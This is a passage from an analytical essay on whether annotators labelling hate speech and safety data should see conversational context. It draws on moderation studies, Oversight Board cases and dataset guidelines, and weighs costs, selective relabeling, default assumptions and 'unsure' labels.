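The first two arguments are weaker than they look. The 95% consists mostly of harmless comments, and more than half of the comments flagged in either condition received different labels with and without context. Annotators can skip the context for banned content only if they can recognise the content without it. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" may be grooming, but annotators can't tell from the sentence alone.

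### How much does context cost?

Xenos and colleagues say that showing context can add "significant additional cost", while Ljubešić and colleagues say the two methods have comparable costs. Neither team reports hours or wages. Both claims could be true, because the teams organised the work differently.

Xenos and colleagues drew comments at random from an archive and showed each with its parent. The comments averaged about 57 words and the parents 69, so annotators had more than twice as much to read. Ljubešić and colleagues had annotators label every comment in a thread, so each comment also served as context for later ones. The annotators read roughly the same number of words as when the comments were shuffled.

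Suppose a team wants labels for 20 comments, each with at least ten earlier comments in its thread. If the 20 come from different threads, annotators have to read at least 220 comments. If the 20 are consecutive comments in a single thread, reading 30 may be enough.

Despite this saving, using whole threads has drawbacks. The YouTube comments came from only 100 threads, and comments in one thread tend to be about the same thing, so a random sample of the same size would cover far more topics. Whole threads are also an inefficient way to find something rare, such as replies that challenge hate.

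A team that can't show annotators whole threads could start with the video's title. When Ljubešić and colleagues looked at comments that annotators had called violent in one condition and acceptable in the other, most of the differences seemed to depend more on the video's topic and the discussion as a whole than on the neighbouring replies. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from reading examples, but a title gives annotators only one more line to read.

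Crowdworkers may also skip the context, as in the early Wikipedia trials, unless they have to answer a question about it. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* had annotators record whether each reply agreed with its parent, a question that would make them read the parent even if nobody needed the answer.

The rule that nobody should label hate speech in isolation is therefore good advice for a team that can label whole threads, especially as agreement also rose slightly in the YouTube experiment. For a random sample from a large archive, providing context for every item adds enough work that a more selective approach makes sense.

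### A poem with seven images missing

In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight images that readers swipe through. The poem criticised the government and people's indifference to its policies, and called on readers to protest. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't a "puto" (a slur for a gay man), a "trava" (a slur for a trans woman), a woman, a pensioner or a student.

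Software at Meta, which owns Instagram, picked out the second image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it for breaking the rules on hateful conduct, and Meta recorded a strike against the account. The user appealed, but a second reviewer upheld the decision.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's moderation decisions. Once the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts looked at the whole carousel and restored the image. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concludes that it was "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to recognise a permitted use of the slurs without seeing the full poem.

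However, seeing the poem might not have been enough. Meta tells its moderators not to infer a writer's intent because, it says, guessing invites bias. They may consider intent only when the post states it explicitly, for example by saying "I denounce the use of" a slur, which few poets do. The Board thought that this guidance and the missing images would each have led to the wrong decision. Annotators need guidelines that let them use context, as well as an interface that shows it.

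The Board recommended that moderators see every image in a carousel. Meta replied in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that many images can be judged on their own, and that longer reviews could create a backlog. It said it might show the full carousel only to teams that specialise in context. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still in the early stages of assessing the idea.

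Meta's concern is reasonable, although it gives no figures for the delay. A compromise would be to show the full carousel whenever the software detects a slur. Meta's rules allow people to use slurs to condemn abuse or to describe themselves, so the other images are likely to matter in these cases.

Missing context doesn't explain every mistake with carousels. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* concerns a nine-image post from Brazil about older lesbian couples. Two of the images contained a slur, but Meta removed a different one. Even a moderator who saw only that image would have found no slur. Meta may have mixed up the images, though the Board doesn't give a cause in its decision.

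Users can also supply the context themselves. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed and later restored. One was a comment from Ecuador that called someone "cholo", a word that can be a slur for indigenous and mixed-race people. In the appeal, the writer explained that it was an affectionate greeting to a friend. Meta now lets people add such explanations when they appeal.

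Gathering context through appeals takes little work, because only disputed decisions need it and it comes from somebody who knows the situation. But the post stays down in the meantime, some people never appeal, and others will lie. Appeals also don't help with reward data, since nobody appeals against a preference between two chatbot answers.

### Matching the label to its use

Moderators who read threads should be tested against labels from annotators who read them too. A company that used labels made from isolated snippets would mark its moderators wrong whenever they correctly recognised a joke between friends that looked like a violation on its own.

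In-context labels can be better training data even for a filter that receives single messages, because its decisions affect people in real conversations. Isolated labels give annotators the same information as the filter, but they can misrepresent how often a message is hostile. Suppose a sentence is hostile in 20% of the conversations where it appears, but 90% of annotators who see it alone imagine a quarrel and flag it. Isolated labels would train the filter to score the sentence at 90%. In-context labels from a representative sample would train it to give a score of 20%, which is the best estimate possible without access to the conversation.

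Isolated labels are the better choice when readers will see the item on its own, as with a username or a search suggestion. They are also good enough when context rarely changes the label.

A reward model usually receives a dialogue, so annotators should see the same dialogue, including any instructions from the operator. Annotators who see only part of it may judge the answer against the wrong request. If they see extra information, such as a profile of the user, developers should give it to the reward model too, because otherwise the labels can depend on information the model doesn't have. The exception is measuring risk to a particular user, where annotators need the full profile even if the chatbot didn't have it.

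### Showing context only where it matters

The simplest selective method is to label everything in isolation, then have annotators relabel, with context, the items they flagged. The table uses data from the earlier experiments to estimate how well this would have worked. The estimates assume that relabeling would have produced the same labels as the original in-context condition, and that the later review of the tweets covered every changed label.

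| Sample | Comments needing a second look | Label changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 31% |
| Random news comments | 7.2% | At least 86% |
| Tweets with an earlier tweet | 18% | 81% |
| Reddit comments found through hate words, as hate or not hate | 25% | About 43% |

On Twitter, annotators could have found four-fifths of the label changes by reading the thread for fewer than one tweet in five. The method did much worse on Wikipedia and Reddit because annotators recheck only the comments they have already labeled, so they can only remove labels. They miss insults that look harmless on their own, and a team using this method would therefore always find that context made comments look better.

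Xenos and colleagues tried to predict which comments depend on context, including those that look worse with it. They trained their best model, based on BERT, on comments labeled both with and without context. Given only a comment's text, it ranked a random context-sensitive comment above a random one that wasn't context-sensitive about 80% of the time. Linear regression did so 72% of the time.

This model picked the 250 comments mentioned earlier. About 40% of them were sensitive, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. Annotators also said more often that the parent comment had helped them with the picked comments.

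This makes the model useful for building a dataset with many context-sensitive comments, but much less convincing as a way to decide who sees context. The 250 picks were the model's best candidates from an archive of about two million comments, and 60% of them weren't context-sensitive. If 17% of the archive is sensitive, as the random sample suggests, the picks left out more than 300,000 sensitive comments.

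The paper doesn't report how many comments annotators would need to see in context to catch most of the sensitive ones, but the ranking score allows a rough estimate. If the model's scores for sensitive and insensitive comments follow bell curves of equal width, annotators would need to see the parent for a little over 40% of all comments to catch 80% of the sensitive ones. Given the average lengths above, they would read about a third fewer words than if they saw every parent, but would miss a fifth of the sensitive comments. That might be worthwhile for a large project, but hardly for a small one that would first have to collect both kinds of label to train the model.

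The team also improved the predictions without collecting more human labels. They used the model to score new comments, then added the 1,000 with the highest sensitivity scores to the training data, using those scores as labels. They trained a new model on the expanded data and repeated the process. The error fell over several rounds, with little further gain after the fourth.

The method can fail on comments with ordinary wording. For example, nothing in "Great argument!" shows that it follows an insult. Adding the parent comment to the model's input didn't improve the predictions, although the team tried only simple ways to add it. The model may also be better at spotting comments that look better in context than comments that look worse, because the training data contained two and a half times as many of the first kind.

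### Stating a default situation

When annotators can't have the real context, the guideline can at least give them all the same one to assume. Vidgen and colleagues do this for the MLCommons tests. By default, the user is an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The user is one of three types: a typical adult, one who wants to cause harm, or one at risk of self-harm. The last two ask basic questions and don't know any tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

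The paper also states that the default excludes financial advice, education, therapy and customer service, so a model that does well on the tests isn't necessarily safe for those uses. Stating the default takes only a few paragraphs, and it lets a developer with a different product see that the results may not apply. But the paper doesn't compare judgments made with and without the default, so it doesn't show how many labels the default changes.

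A default can also make labels worse. In the earlier example about setting a fire, 32% of annotators called the act wrong because some imagined a campfire and others arson. If everyone follows a guideline to assume a campfire, the figure falls to 5%. On the camping forum, where the right figure was 9.5%, this reduces the error from 22.5 points to 4.5. On a forum where half the fires are arson, the right figure is 50%, and the default increases the error from 18 points to 45. Annotators agree more in both cases. The main safeguard is that anyone who reads the guideline can see what the annotators assumed.

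Other guidelines tell annotators which verdict to give when context is missing, rather than which situation to assume. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a collection of posts for testing whether AI can detect mental health crises, tells annotators to assign no label when the information is incomplete or ambiguous, unless there are clear indicators. This keeps weak cases out of the crisis labels. But some ambiguous posts will come from people in danger, and if a model flags one of those, it would count as an error.

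Guidelines also need defaults for claims that annotators can't check. Oesterling and colleagues list requests framed as hypothetical among the cases where an unclear policy leads model annotators to disagree. A guideline could settle many of these cases by having annotators apply the earlier test of whether the harm would remain if the claim were true.

A default sometimes hides the problem of missing context without solving it. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labelled recordings under an instruction not to infer anything about the speaker's identity. The label for one recording depended on whether the speaker was using a form of the n-word as an insult or as a reclaimed word. The instruction sensibly stops annotators from guessing a speaker's race from their voice, but it also prevents them from considering race, the fact that would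 help most in deciding the label.

### Letting annotators say they can't tell

Another recording in the same study included the Spanish word "monstruo" (monster). The annotators never reached a consensus because they couldn't work out who or what the speaker meant. A forced choice between "toxic" and "not toxic" would have hidden this uncertainty. If annotators had been able to answer something like "cannot tell, because I don't know who the monster is", the researchers would have known what to look for.

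*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, has a "Needs Caution" label for texts without enough context. Developers can later convert this label to "safe" or "unsafe" to suit their product, without a new round of annotation. For example, a filter for a children's app might block these texts, while a tool for crime researchers might let them through.

But *Aegis2.0* also tells annotators to choose "Needs Caution" when they aren't sure whether a text is toxic. The label therefore mixes texts that lack a crucial fact with texts that are borderline. More context might settle the first kind, but it would help little with the second. The form in *"You" Is Not Toxic* has a similar flaw. It puts "Hard to say" between "Not toxic" and "Toxic", so annotators could easily choose it to mean "slightly toxic".

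Even when annotators can answer "unsure", they may rarely do so. *FalseReject* includes a "Not Sure" answer but says it "should rarely be used". In the news experiment by Xenos and colleagues, annotators who saw the parent comment could answer "unsure", but at least one did so for only 71 of the 10,000 comments. In the Twitch experiment, by contrast, when annotators didn't see the chat, the majority couldn't identify the broken rule for 33% of messages. Those annotators knew a moderator had acted, so they had reason to suspect they were missing something.

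The biggest weakness of letting annotators mark a snippet as unclear is that it catches only the gaps in context that they notice. People who see "Keep the hell out" on its own don't feel unsure, because it makes sense as a hostile order. Workers who earn a fixed fee per item can also use the option to avoid hard judgments, which is probably why some guidelines discourage it.

Asking annotators to name the missing fact would help with both problems, because it takes some effort and makes them think about their assumptions. A short menu could list the usual candidates, such as the speaker, the purpose and the earlier messages, with a box for anything else. People won't always name the same fact, as the advice questions written for ClarifyDelphi showed. None of the projects above tested whether such a menu improves the labels, and it would be useful only if somebody then found the missing facts.

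### Labelling one item in several contexts

If the real context is unknown, researchers can write several possible contexts and have annotators label the comment in each. Suppose 10% of annotators flag a comment in a friendly conversation and 90% flag it in a hostile one. The comment should then score 26% on a forum where a fifth of the conversations are hostile, and 58% on one where three-fifths are. Developers can calculate both scores from the same labels, whereas labeling the comment in isolation gives them a single score based on whatever context the annotators imagined.

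Adding context requires much more annotation. *ModelCitizens* collected about 15,000 ratings for the bare statements, and adding conversations generated by GPT-4o brought the total to about 41,000.

Written contexts can also lead annotators to a particular answer. In one statement in *ModelCitizens*, a man was wearing a Muslim headscarf when he came to America, and a woman asked him to take it off. The statement alone doesn't make clear whether the writer approves. In one conversation generated by GPT-4o, the next comment says that such things often happen because of "a lack of understanding or fear of what's different". This comment adds an interpretation of the story but no facts about the man or the woman, so annotators may end up rating GPT-4o's view of the statement.

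The order of the task may also have influenced the ratings. Annotators rated the bare statements before the conversations so that the conversations wouldn't affect their view of the statements. But annotators who saw the same statement twice might have stuck to their first rating, or guessed that the conversation was meant to change it.

Writers could reduce the risk of leading annotators by sticking to facts, such as who is speaking and what happened before, and not commenting on what the item means. A version with an irrelevant context would show how much the ratings change just because there is more to read. Even then, developers have to estimate how common each context is in real use, and the writers may not have thought of the one that matters.

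### Recording what annotators saw

Whichever method a team uses, it can store the context with the label. A useful record would include the earlier messages and title shown on screen, anything the annotator knew about the speaker, and the guideline version. Without this record, later users can't tell an isolated label from an in-context one or check whether a surprising label made sense at the time. The Oversight Board ran into this difficulty with the Argentine poem. It asked Meta when moderators can see a full carousel, and Meta answered but refused to let the Board publish the details.

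Storing context costs very little, but protecting privacy is harder. Links to the original messages expose less than copies do, but they stop working when people delete their posts, as Menini and colleagues found on Twitter. Copies preserve even the messages that somebody wanted to remove. A team could restrict access to the copies and publish only a description of what annotators saw.

A record of what annotators were shown doesn't prove that they read it. Schouten and colleagues had annotators mark the words in the comment or its context that corresponded to parts of the comment's meaning, such as its subject. If someone labels "A green study?" toxic and marks the earlier word "brainless", readers can see what the label depended on and decide whether they agree. Marking words takes much longer than answering yes or no, so the form begins with a few quick questions that let annotators skip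 the rest for comments that are clearly harmless or merely rude.
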